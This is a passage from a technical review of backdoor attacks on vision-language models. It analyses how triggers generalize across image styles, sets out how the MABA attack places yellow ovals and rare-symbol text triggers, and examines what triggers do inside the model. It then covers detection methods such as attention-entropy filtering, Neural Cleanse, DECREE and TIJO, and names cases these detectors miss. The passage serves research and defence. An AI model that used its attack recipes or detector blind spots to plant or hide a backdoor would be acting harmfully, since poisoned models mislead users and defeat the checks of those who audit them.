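The simplified model from the section on frozen encoders shows how that could happen, and why so few photographs help. Suppose the patch moves the embedding of a restyled picture by $\delta_s$ and that of a photograph by $\delta_p$. Training on restyled pictures makes the readout weights proportional to $\delta_s$, so the patch shifts a photograph's score in proportion to $\delta_s \cdot \delta_p$. If the two moves are equally long, a photograph's score shifts by only $\cos\theta$ times as much as a restyled picture's,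 where $\theta$ is the angle between the moves.

Suppose training adds 13.8 to the target's log-odds on restyled pictures, as in the section on text triggers, which raises its probability to 99%. With a cosine of 0.9, a photograph gets 12.4 of that and the probability reaches 96%. With a cosine of 0.5, it gets 6.9 and the probability reaches only 9%. A moderate difference in how the encoder responds to the patch could therefore make the backdoor fail almost completely.

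Suppose 2% of the pictures are now replaced with photographs. The tuning set had about 20,000 examples, so a 5% poisoning rate means about 1,000 triggered ones, and about 20 of those would be photographs if the researchers spread the trigger evenly. As before, each example's push shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. Once the model has learned the restyled pictures, the 980 restyled examples have a total push of about $980 \times 0.01 \approx 10$ and the 20 photographs about $20 \times 0.91 \approx 18$, so the photographs have most of the influence on training. This is only an illustration, but it fits the sudden recovery.

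WaNet loses its strength much earlier. Its warp probably moves the frozen encoder's output so little that it needs hundreds of triggered photographs.

DualKey's results follow no trend. Under Realism, it succeeded 91.20% of the time when 80% of the pictures were restyled, 1.24% of the time when 98% were, and 39.94% of the time when all were. Under Expressionism, it nearly failed when 80% of the pictures were ordinary. Such large differences between neighbouring settings suggest that individual runs vary a lot, so DualKey's perfect score under Expressionism is weak evidence of robustness.

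The mixtures are closer to real tuning than the fully restyled sets, because a developer usually combines data from several sources and an attacker supplies only some of it. But the tests leave out a realistic case in which the attacker's triggered pictures are all in an unusual style, such as painting, and the developer's clean ones are all photographs. The style would then predict the target output, so the model might learn to respond to it, ignore the patch on the user's photographs, and give the attacker's answer to any painting.

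### Shifts in the questions and answers

Changing the questions hardly affected the text triggers. The researchers tuned OpenFlamingo on the shortened or expanded questions, again with 5% of examples poisoned, and tested it with the original kind. On Flickr-30K, AddSent, the two lengths of TextBadNets and the two lengths of GCG all succeeded between 96.93% and 100% of the time. This is to be expected, since the embedding table gives a fixed string the same vectors in a long question as in a short one.

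StyleBkd's success rate was only 13.44% after tuning on expanded questions and 23.52% after tuning on shortened ones. The supplement gives these results scores of 0.01 and 0.93, which can't both be right. A score of 0.93 implies an original success rate of about 25%, which would make the other score about 0.53. StyleBkd was already weak before the shift, and expanding the questions roughly halved its success rate.

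Changing the answers did little harm to most attacks and sometimes helped. Blended, AddSent and GCG stayed above 99% on Flickr-30K for both versions, and WaNet, which had collapsed when the pictures changed, exceeded 96%. The researchers call this surprising, but the triggered pictures and questions look the same in training as in use, and only the wording of the normal answers differs.

StyleBkd and InputAware are exceptions. StyleBkd almost stopped working, with success rates of 0.49% on one answer set and 4.99% on the other. InputAware succeeded 78.81% of the time on one set and 26.11% on the other. Shortened answers helped InputAware according to the paper but hurt it according to the supplement, so one of them probably has the two sets reversed.

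### Two proposed causes

The researchers draw two conclusions from these results about what makes a trigger carry over. The first is that it should be distinctive and independent of any particular model or kind of picture. Blended and the rare text strings fit this description. However, the patch is just as independent and it failed, while GCG depends on a model's gradients and was the most reliable text trigger. The word "distinctive" can account for both cases, but the paper doesn't measure distinctiveness, so nobody could use the rule to predict how a new trigger would fare.

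One could test this by measuring whether the trigger shifts the encoder's output by a similar vector in the attacker's images and the user's. The overlay covers much of the image, which would make similar shifts more likely and may also explain why it outperforms the patch at low poisoning rates.

The second conclusion is that the trigger competes with the meaningful parts of the picture, and an attack generalizes better when the model relies less on those parts. On this account, Blended works partly because it dims the whole scene. The evidence comes from the tests with altered answers. For four attacks, the researchers used CLIP to calculate how much the new answers lowered the match between picture and text in clean and triggered pairs. The match fell more in clean pairs for InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, by totals of 94.15, 28.82 and 15.75 respectively, and more in triggered pairs for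 StyleBkd, by 269.22.

These totals sum over up to 20,000 examples, so even InputAware's total is an average difference of only about 0.005 in cosine similarity. Four attacks, chosen because their results were extreme, can't establish a general rule either. The totals also measure how well CLIP matches the training examples, which gives little evidence about which part of a picture the tuned model uses. The idea may still be right, since covering the main subject of a picture should make its normal caption less likely.

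### MABA

The researchers built their own attack, the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA), on these two ideas. The visible pattern consists of semi-transparent yellow ovals, which they chose because earlier work had found that vision-language models respond strongly to shape. The attack places the ovals over the parts of the picture that matter most for the correct answer:

1. Divide the picture into regions.
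2. Add regions one at a time, each time choosing those that best match the question and the correct answer, and stop when another region adds almost nothing. These regions form the mask $m_c$.
3. Do the same for the attacker's answer, which gives the mask $m_p$.
4. Keep the regions that are in $m_c$ but not in $m_p$, and blend the ovals into them.

With $I$ the picture, $\tau$ the pattern of ovals and $\alpha = 0.5$, the altered picture is

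$$m = m_c \odot (1 - m_p), \qquad I' = (1-m)\odot I + m \odot \big[(1-\alpha)I + \alpha\tau\big]$$

For example, an image might show several skiers on a slope, one of them in a yellow jacket, while the target caption is about a banana. The skiers support the correct caption. If the jacket also supports the banana caption, the attack covers the other skiers and leaves the jacket visible. The attack scores image regions with an outside model such as CLIP, so the attacker doesn't need the victim model.

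MABA*, a version with a text trigger, also modifies the question. A language tool labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and the attack puts a pair of rare symbols around it.

### MABA's scores on three models

The researchers tested MABA on OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2 with restyled tuning data, 5% of it poisoned. Each cell in the table gives the Expressionism score, then the Realism score. The paper prints these two headings in the opposite order, but DualKey's scores of 1.00 and 0.54 on OpenFlamingo match the paper's main results only if the headings are swapped.

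| Trigger | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 | Mean as printed | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Patch | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| DualKey | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| MABA* | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |

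The paper's headline gain of 36.4% is the difference between the mean generalization scores of MABA (0.682) and the patch (0.318), so it is a gain of 36.4 points in generalization score, not in attack success rate. The printed means leave out the last of the six scores in each row. With all six included, the gain is 34.5 points.

The 86% gain also cited for this work matches a single test of an earlier trigger, one large yellow oval in the centre of the image. With Expressionism training images, the oval succeeded on 93.74% of COCO images and the patch on 7.68%, a difference of 86.06 points. The oval was placed without any search for important regions, yet its success rate implies a score of at least 0.94, higher than MABA's 0.81 in the same style. The shape, color and size of the ovals may therefore matter more than where they go, but MABA's pattern was not tested in random places.

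The average also obscures that the more successful attack depended on the model. On OpenFlamingo and Otter, MABA averaged 0.80 and the patch 0.16. On BLIP-2, MABA averaged 0.24 and the patch 0.48. The patch averaged 0.48 because it kept almost all its success under one style and lost it under the other. OpenFlamingo and Otter used the same vision encoder and language model in these tests, so their close agreement adds little independent evidence.

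The researchers suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because tuning changes fewer of its parameters. But Blended still scored 0.98 on it, so BLIP-2 doesn't resist every attack. MABA*'s perfect scores on the other two models may come largely from the text part of its trigger, since the questions didn't change in this test and text triggers at 5% were already close to their maximum.

Blended beats both versions of MABA on average. The researchers argue for MABA because Blended's fixed overlay across the whole picture is harder to hide, but MABA's yellow ovals over the main subject of a photograph are also easy to notice.

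### A larger and noisier dataset

The researchers also tested MABA on the 350,000-example tuning set from the section on borrowed triggers. They drew it from an instruction collection (M3IT), captioned web images (CC3M) and their own data with altered images and text. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, MABA succeeded on 95.32% of COCO pictures and 94.31% of Flickr-30K pictures. MABA* reached 99.98% and 100.00%.

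The abstract's claim of 97% success at this rate is therefore true of MABA* but not of MABA, which passed 97% only at a rate of 0.5%. On COCO, Blended was the only older trigger to reach 97%, although the paper's text implies that all of them did. On Flickr-30K, Blended reached 98.81% and the patch 64.93%.

MABA's advantage over the patch shrinks as the number of altered examples grows. With 0.5% of examples altered, the two were level on COCO, and at 1% the patch was slightly ahead of MABA's 98.06%. This agrees with the mixing experiment, since a simple patch can still work on different images when the set is large and includes many ordinary pictures. In such a set, MABA's benefit is that it needs less poisoned data.

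### Restyled pictures and real ones

Later papers haven't tested the same kind of shift. *BackdoorVLM* reran a simplified MABA*, but with training and test data from similar sources, so its high success rates provide little evidence about how well the attack works under domain shift.

Wang and colleagues report that MTAttack's triggers generalize well across datasets. Their two captioning datasets, Flickr-30K and COCO, both contain everyday photographs, so the difference is mild. VLOOD's results support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* also found high success rates on both COCO and Flickr-30K in tests that trained on ordinary pictures. Moving from one collection of photographs to another seems to weaken these attacks only slightly.

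The researchers acknowledge that a diffusion model may not reproduce the variety of real differences, and added a test with four simulated image flaws: noise, motion blur, changed brightness and snow. Blended succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, InputAware 22% to 24%, and LowFrequency 3% to 50%. They didn't test the patch, whose failure most needs a second test.

Restyled sets also differ from real collections in that every picture has been through the same generator, which tends to smooth fine texture. The attacker then pastes a square of raw noise on top, and this patch may stand out more than it would against a photograph's natural grain. If so, the patch's collapse would reflect the generator more than the change of style. Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion at a very low strength, which keeps their appearance but gives them its texture, would separate the two explanations. A test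 with real differences in content, such as an attacker's street photographs and a user's medical scans, would address the more practical question of whether a trigger still works when the subject changes.

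## What the trigger does inside the model

Attack success rates give little information about how a trigger works. Several research groups have looked inside backdoored models to find which parts of the input produce the attacker's answer. Much of their evidence is heatmaps for one or two pictures, but in a few experiments they changed the input and recorded the effect.

### Deleting almost the whole picture

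The clearest of these experiments used TrojVLM, in which the trigger is a 20-pixel patch and the target output is text inserted into an otherwise correct caption. BLIP-2's encoder turns a picture into 257 vectors. Lyu and colleagues kept only the 1% that contained the patch, or two to three vectors, and set the others to zero.

The attack still had a high success rate. In their example, the model wrote the attacker's sentence, followed by a caption about a man in a white shirt and black pants. When they set every vector to zero, the model wrote only the caption. The model evidently writes that caption by default when it has no picture, so the remaining vectors contributed little besides the attacker's text.

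The patch's own vectors are therefore enough to produce the target output. Vectors from elsewhere in the picture may be enough too, because a vision encoder mixes information between squares and could spread some information about the patch to them. Deleting the patch's vectors and keeping the rest would test this, but Lyu and colleagues don't report that experiment.

The patch doesn't need a fixed position either. When Lyu and colleagues put it in a random place in each picture, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on Flickr8k captions and 94.5% on OK-VQA questions, compared with 97.9% and 98.1% when it was always in the upper left corner. This fits the assumption behind backdoor infection, in which Wang and colleagues activate a text backdoor by making one image vector, at any position in the sequence, resemble the trigger word.

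### What the model still takes from the picture

An attack that inserts text into a correct answer works only if the model can still use the rest of the picture. Visual question answering provides the best evidence that it can. After deleting the attacker's sentence, Lyu and colleagues measured a VQA score of 45.7 on triggered OK-VQA pictures and 43.4 on clean ones. On VQAv2, the scores were 66.2 and 65.5.

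They also used Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that *BackdoorVLM* later applied to its own triggers. Grad-CAM weights a layer's output by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that output would affect the answer. At the encoder's last layer, the heatmap for one triggered picture highlighted both the patch and the region the question was about. Without the patch, the heatmap looked much like the clean model's.

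BLIP-2's connector condenses the picture into 32 vectors, and in another example the heatmaps at this stage differed from vector to vector. One covered a broad area that included the patch, though only weakly. Three others each covered one of the plates in the picture, which were relevant to the question. Lyu and colleagues infer that the connector keeps different pieces of the picture in different vectors, so the trigger and the ordinary content can reach the language model together.

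TrojVLM keeps the encoder frozen, so any difference between the encoder heatmaps of the clean and backdoored models must come from the gradient, which passes back through the retrained connector. The difference therefore reflects a change in how the connector uses the encoder's output.

An overlay may leave less of the picture usable than a patch does, because it changes every square and no part of the picture reaches the encoder intact. When Lyu and colleagues tried Blended, an overlay trigger, as a baseline, the VQA score on triggered pictures was 20.3 on OK-VQA and 38.5 on VQAv2, compared with 39.8 and 62.5 for a plain patch. However, the lower scores could also come from how the baselines taught the model its target text.

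### Heatmaps for a patch and an overlay

In *BackdoorVLM*'s two-picture comparison, described in the section on borrowed triggers, the heatmap centered on the patch but spread out for the Blended overlay. *BackdoorVLM* computed these heatmaps at LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, with the fixed refusal as the target output. For both triggers, the backdoored models' heatmaps were more spread out over the main objects than the clean model's.

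The spread-out heatmap is weak support for the benchmark's suggestion that the model needs to detect only part of the overlay, because a trigger that covers the whole picture should produce a spread-out heatmap even if the model needs all of it. A better test would be to erase parts of the overlay and measure how much has to remain for the trigger to work. Faint full-picture triggers in MTAttack still worked after cropping, but the search had optimized them on cropped pictures.

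The heatmaps also come from models in which both triggers worked. At a 1% poisoning rate, the patch never produced the fixed refusal on LLaVA, so the patch model in the heatmaps was presumably trained on more altered examples. How a model processes a trigger it has learned may not explain why it learned one trigger sooner than another.

### Attention collapse

A language model computes its answer in a stack of layers. At each layer, the position that will produce the next token takes a weighted average of the vectors before it. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. Each layer computes several of these averages in parallel, in units called attention heads.

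Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, measured how the weights change when a trigger is present. They studied models customized through fine-tuning services, where the provider tunes the model on examples a customer uploads. An attacker can hide triggered examples in the upload. In the tests, 10% of the examples had a small black square in the center of the picture and the same fixed answer.

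For each picture, they took the attention from the first answer token to LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors, averaged it over the heads, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy, where $a_t$ is the weight on image vector $t$:

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{576} a_t \ln a_t$$

The entropy of the attention weights over a picture's 576 squares is highest, at $\ln 576 \approx 6.4$, when the weights are all equal. It would be about 2.9 if four squares held 80% of the weight and the other 20% was spread evenly over the rest. Rong and colleagues found that triggered pictures tended to have lower entropy than clean ones because the weight moved to the trigger, which they call attention collapse.

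The collapse appears only in some layers. To find them, Rong and colleagues fitted two bell curves to each layer's entropy values and divided the distance between the two averages by the combined spread. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, the choice of layers made a large difference to how well entropy identified the triggered examples:

| Layers used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
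| All layers | 48.13% | 95.17% |
| Separation of at least 1.0 | 96.90% | 90.66% |
| Separation of at least 2.0 | 98.82% | 94.69% |
| Separation of at least 3.0 | No layer qualified | – |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that had the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered examples that the method flagged. The training set had 6,218 examples, about 622 of them triggered. The method would therefore flag roughly 640 clean examples if it used all layers, and about seven if it used only the layers with a separation of at least 2.0.

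Attention collapse is better established than the heatmap findings, since the evidence covers thousands of examples, four datasets and two models. With the chosen layers, precision was at least 92% throughout, and recall ranged from 80% to nearly 100%. The signal was weaker for less compact triggers. When each picture had several patches spread over a grid, precision fell to 78.81% and recall to 88.56%. A checkerboard patch lowered precision to 80.10%. The tests used various kinds of patches, and an overlay covering the whole picture might not concentrate attention at all.

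Attention collapse differs from the TrojVLM result, where the model kept using the relevant part of the picture. The results probably differ because TrojVLM's model has to describe the picture as well as insert the attacker's text, whereas a model that gives the same fixed answer to every triggered input can ignore the picture. The studies also measured different parts of the model. Lyu and colleagues made heatmaps at the encoder and connector, while Rong and colleagues recorded attention in the language model.

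### When the question stops mattering

If the answer depends only on the trigger, changing the question shouldn't change it. Rong, Huang and colleagues used this idea to check individual inputs in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, a 2026 conference paper. They first tuned LLaVA on ScienceQA with a patch trigger and found that the answer token gave a larger share of its attention to the image, instead of the text, on triggered inputs than on clean ones.

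The check replaces every token of the question with a random token from the model's vocabulary and leaves the picture alone. This is much harsher than rewording, because the new question is nonsense. The model answers both versions, and two tests compare the answers:

1. *Repeated wording.* The input is suspicious if the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length.
2. *Stable confidence.* The check computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over each answer. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, the input is suspicious.

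The second test relies on a model becoming less certain when the question makes no sense. Entropy at a given step is about 0.06 when the model gives one token 99% probability and another 1%, and 3.0 when it divides the probability equally among 20 tokens. As Rong and colleagues replaced 10%, 50% and then all of the question's tokens, entropy rose on clean inputs but stayed abnormally stable on triggered ones.

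According to the method description, the check flags an input only when both tests agree. According to the ablation discussion, however, each test catches attacks that the other misses, which fits a rule where either test is enough. The check doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the token probabilities, so a user who sees only the answer text can't run it.

The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, tuned on ScienceQA or on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams. The trigger was a patch or a Blended overlay, the target was a fixed refusal, and the poisoning rate was 10%. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 91.19% to 100% of the time. With the check, at most 0.30% of triggered inputs still produced the refusal, and accuracy on clean questions fell by at most 0.01 points. Three defences that clean up the picture before it reaches the model left the success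 rate above 69% in every setting.

Rong and colleagues also tried conditions that should make detection harder. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the check.

| Condition | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoning rate | – / 4.77% | – / 1.67% |
| Refusals in varied wording | 97.67% / 3.78% | 99.31% / 4.54% |
| Image trigger plus an added word | 32.02% / 4.46% | 21.76% / 0.69% |

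The search for repeated phrases fails when the wording varies, which probably explains the few attacks that escaped the check. About 14% of the successful patch attacks escaped it with the combined trigger, and about 4% did when the wording varied.

The result for the combined trigger is hard to interpret. Replacing every token of the question deletes the added word, so if the backdoor needed that word, the model's answer would change and the attack would escape detection. Most attacks were detected, so the image half must have activated the backdoor largely on its own. In *BackdoorVLM*, however, the text half had nearly all the effect, and a word paired with a patch reached close to 100% on refusals, far above the 32.02% here. Both discrepancies would make sense if the test inputs had carried only the image half, but the description of the experiment is unclear on this point.

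By the same logic, the check should fail against a text trigger, because it deletes the trigger before comparing the answers. It should also miss the mismatch between picture and question that Zhong and colleagues used as a trigger, because a random question removes it. These gaps are serious because models with a trainable language model learn text triggers easily.

The low rate of false alarms may depend on the datasets. In the group's 2025 paper, the model was told to answer ScienceQA and IconQA questions with only the letter of the correct option. If the format was the same here, a clean answer was a single letter, which could hardly share a phrase with anything, while the attacker's answer was a full sentence. Captions would be a harder test, because a clean model may describe a picture in similar words whatever the question is.

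The general idea is older than vision-language models. STRIP, a method reviewed in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), strongly perturbs an input and treats an unchanged prediction as a sign of a trigger. High confidence has been a doubtful sign of a trigger because models also tend to be confident on examples from their training data. *ConfGuard* (2025), a detector for text-only models, checked for this problem using 2,000 training examples per test and found consistently few false alarms.

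Models that write out their reasoning before answering give a defender more to examine. In an example from *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model correctly recognizes a stop sign before the trigger turns its reasoning towards the attacker's answer. The proposed detector looks for a passage that changes the model's answer a great deal while its entropy changes little. Because the model uses the picture and the question normally at first, a check for whether it ignores the question might miss this kind of trigger.

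### What attention can show about cause

Attention weights measure how much of each vector a layer mixes in, not how much the answer depends on it. A layer can put most of its weight on a patch whose contribution later layers discard, and a patch with a small weight can carry the information that decides the answer. Grad-CAM comes closer to measuring influence because it uses gradients, but a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict what happens when a whole patch is deleted.

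In the collapse experiments, Rong and colleagues removed the examples flagged by entropy and tuned the model again. On LLaVA, this cut the attack's success rate from at least 82.80% to at most 1.40%, which confirms that entropy finds the examples that plant the backdoor. The result doesn't show that concentrated attention produces the attacker's answer, since an earlier layer recognizing the patch could cause both.

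An attacker who controls the training can also shape the attention weights. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* includes an attack on text models that uses a training loss to make chosen heads concentrate on the trigger. Attention entropy averaged over all the heads didn't expose the attack. Rong and colleagues average over the heads within each layer, so their method might also miss concentration in only a few heads.

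Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internals and measuring the effect. The same dissertation found heads in backdoored text classifiers whose attention moved from a meaningful word, such as "brilliant" in a film review, to the trigger. Removing those heads improved accuracy on triggered inputs, so the heads contributed to the wrong answers.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used activation patching to study backdoors in text models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This method copies internal values from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The backdoors were planted during pre-training and made the models switch language. The models formed a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers, which would be roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model.

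Comparable evidence for image triggers is mostly observational. Zhong and colleagues mapped the most active attention head in each layer for a picture of a cat wearing a tie. When the question matched the picture, the backdoored model put more weight on the cat in layers 9 and 13, while the clean model put more on the tie. The two models were similar in deeper layers. When the question mentioned a dog, the backdoored model put extra weight on the cat in every layer. This would be expected if the model compares the question with the picture, but it is one example, and Zhong and colleagues call for further study.

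*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared two image classifiers built on the CLIP ViT-L/14 vision encoder, one tuned on clean pictures and one on pictures with a patch trigger. It used a method that assigns a concept to each attention head, and found that the patch changed these concepts a great deal in the backdoored classifier but hardly at all in the clean one. The small change in the clean classifier supports the explanation for why a frozen encoder makes a patch hard to learn, but the large change in the backdoored one can't happen when the encoder stays frozen.

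The work on language triggers also found that many of the attention heads the trigger activates normally represent the output language. The backdoor appears to reuse existing parts of the model instead of relying on separate ones. If image backdoors do the same, removing one by deleting the heads it uses would also damage the model's ordinary answers.

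## Checking a finished model for a backdoor

Detecting a backdoor through attention entropy requires the training examples, and checking single inputs works only once an attacker has sent the trigger. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights and perhaps some clean pictures, and doesn't know what the attacker planted. They can still search the model for input patterns that behave like a trigger, a method called trigger inversion that began with image classifiers.

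### The smallest pattern for each class

The method comes from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Normally, many pixels of a stop sign have to change before a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. If an attacker has planted a 16-pixel trigger for "speed limit", changing those 16 pixels is enough on any sign. The smallest pattern that makes the classifier put every picture in the attacker's class is therefore no larger than the trigger, while other classes should need much larger patterns.

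The checker needs the weights and a set of correctly labeled pictures. For each class $c$, the search adjusts a pattern $\tau$ and a mask $m$, whose values run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it):

$$\min_{m,\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\ell\big(c,\, f((1-m)\odot I + m\odot\tau)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the classifier $f$ assigns more of the altered pictures to class $c$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which penalizes large patterns. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that $f$ still assigns more than 99% of the altered pictures to $c$.

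The search gives one mask size $s_c$ for each class. Let $\tilde s$ be the median size, and let MAD be the median of the distances $|s_c - \tilde s|$. The anomaly index is

$$A_c = \frac{|s_c - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 80, 86, 92, 98, 102, 108, 114, 120 and 126. The median is 100, the median distance from it is 14, and the denominator is about 20.8. The class with the mask of size 12 has an index of 88/20.8, or about 4.2, so the method flags it. The class with the next smallest mask has an index just under 1.

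Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers with between 10 and 2,622 classes. Four had a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger, and two had triggers covering 7%. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for the clean versions. The recovered pattern can differ from the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, a recovered trigger of size 311 activated the backdoor, although the original had a size of 3,481 and was in a different place.

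The time a check takes grows with the number of classes. Checking a model that recognizes 1,283 faces took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card, and checking the largest models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most of the per-class searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### Patterns that nobody planted

In the model with 1,283 faces, the method also flagged 23 classes that the attacker hadn't touched. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because such classes really are easier to attack and the owner may want to know, but these flags could mislead someone trying to find out whether the supplier is dishonest.

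*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows how such false alarms arise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so a classifier that labels it an airplane is working correctly. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find. The paper instead compares the effect of the recovered pattern before and after repairing the model.

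The chance that a model with an index above the threshold of 2 is backdoored depends partly on how common backdoors are. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) puts that chance at more than 95%, but the 95% comes from the normal distribution, in which about that share of values lie within two standard deviations of the middle. If 10 of 1,000 models on a download site are backdoored, and a scan catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the clean ones, about 60 models are flagged and only one in six has a backdoor.

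Mask sizes don't closely follow a normal distribution. If they did, about 29 of the 1,283 classes in the clean face model would have fallen below the lower threshold, but none did.

### What breaks when the model writes text

Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible targets, which a vision-language model doesn't have. LLaVA-1.5's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers. A checker could search only for the first token, since nearly all the difficulty of producing a fixed sentence is in getting that token. Even at the speed of the small face model, 32,000 searches would take more than five days, and they would miss backdoors that append text or swap concepts, because the attacker's words come later in the answer.

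The outlier rule has a similar problem because it assumes that all clean classes need patterns of similar size. Some first tokens, such as "The", are far easier to produce than others, so the sizes would vary widely even in a model with no backdoor.

The triggers themselves also fit the method badly:

- A faint overlay is large by this measure. On LLaVA's 336-by-336-pixel pictures, Blended with a share of 0.2 has a mask size of about 22,600, compared with 900 for a 30-pixel patch. A limit of 22,600 on the smallest pattern is of little use, although a search might still find a smaller one that activates the same backdoor.
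- A text trigger consists of tokens, and a search can't change a token by a small amount.
- A trigger that needs both an image part and a text part won't respond to a search over pictures alone.
- A mismatch between picture and question, the trigger in BadSem, has no fixed pattern to find.

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* measured how the class assumption affects a related defence, filters that look for altered examples. It tested two filters from the classifier literature against VLOOD's attack on captions. Beatrix learns what normal activations look like for each class and flags examples that deviate from them. Spectral Signatures flags examples whose internal representations are outliers.

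| Filter | Attack success rate | CIDEr, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 110.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 99.9% | 110.9 |
| Beatrix | 99.9% | 104.8 |

Beatrix caught 3.57% of the altered examples. The paper attributes this to Beatrix searching through the classes for the one the attacker targeted, when captions don't have classes. If Beatrix screened all 3,000 altered examples, about 2,890 remained, and VLOOD had reached the same success rate with 1,000.

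The paper gives a different reason for the failure of Spectral Signatures: the filter examines the vision encoder's output, while the attack's effect is in the text. That fits the small effect a patch has on a frozen encoder's output. The filter probably also failed because half of VLOOD's training examples contain the trigger, and half of a dataset can't be outliers. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the filter would fail on a dataset with 1% of its examples altered.

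### Scanning the encoder alone

A vision encoder has no classes either, but *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, a detector that inverts triggers without them. BadVision's attacker trained against this detector.

They first showed that scanning a classifier built on an encoder can miss a backdoor in the encoder. They backdoored an encoder so that any triggered picture resembled a particular house number, then trained three classifiers on it and ran Neural Cleanse on each. The house-number classifier had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49. Neural Cleanse had no shortcut to find in these two because they had no class for the attacker's target, although they used the same backdoored encoder.

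DECREE relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder maps every triggered picture to almost the same place. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 pictures:

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.219 | 0.292 |
| Backdoored | 0.244 | 0.990 |

The search looks for the smallest pattern that makes all pictures look alike to the encoder $E$. With $I'_p$ as picture $p$ after adding the pattern, and $\beta$ as a high threshold, it solves

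$$\min_{m,\tau}\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(I'_p), E(I'_q)\big) > \beta$$

(Feng and colleagues print the mask the other way round, with 1 meaning that the pixel stays. Minimizing that mask would maximize the trigger, so the version here follows their description.) A backdoored encoder needs only a small pattern, while a clean one needs a large pattern because its embeddings are spread out. The checker needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled pictures, but not captions or knowledge of the target.

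Feng and colleagues evaluated DECREE on 444 encoders, including versions of CLIP, and reported consistently high accuracy even without pictures from the encoder's training set. They considered only triggers that stay the same for every picture, such as patches. They rejected the alternative of training a classifier on clean and backdoored encoders. The existing method of this kind needs 2,048 of each, and at 48 hours per encoder, training the backdoored ones alone would take about 11 years of computing.

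DECREE scans the image encoder, so it should find nothing in a model that someone backdoored through instruction tuning with a frozen, clean encoder. That encoder is identical to the public one and gets the same score, however strong the backdoor in the connector or the language model. This also holds for VL-Trojan's optimized patch, because the patch moves the embeddings of patched images into a tight cluster in every copy of the encoder, including those in models with no backdoor.

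In this case, the user can also check whether the encoder's weights exactly match the public release, which takes less compute than a scan. If they match, the encoder is as trustworthy as the release, and any backdoor from the tuning is elsewhere in the model. If they don't, a scan makes sense, although legitimate developers also tune encoders, and BadVision's altered encoder scored almost the same as a clean one.

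### Searching for both halves at once

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) designed TIJO (trigger inversion using joint optimization) to search for dual-key backdoors, which need both an image trigger and a text trigger. They tested it on TrojVQA, a collection of more than 800 clean and backdoored models for visual question answering.

These models predate instruction-tuned ones. An object detector picks out 36 regions of the picture and outputs a feature vector for each. A second network combines the vectors with the question and chooses from a fixed list of answers, so the checker can try each answer as the target, as in Neural Cleanse. The detector is clean and the backdoor is in the second network. This arrangement resembles a modern model with a frozen encoder.

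Searching for a patch of pixels failed, because the detector might not pick out a region that contains the patch. Even when Sur and colleagues forced it to, it didn't reliably preserve useful features of a random starting patch, so the search had no gradient to follow. They therefore skipped the pixels and searched for a vector $u$ to add to all 36 region vectors. If $D(I)$ is the detector's output, $x$ the question, $s$ a trigger token and $a$ the answer under test, the search solves

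$$\min_{s,\,u}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(a,\, f(s\oplus x,\; D(I)+u)\big)\Big]$$

It alternates between the two halves:

1. Start with a random $u$ and a default token at the front of the question.
2. Compute how the loss changes with $u$ and with the token's embedding $e_s$. Call the second gradient $g$.
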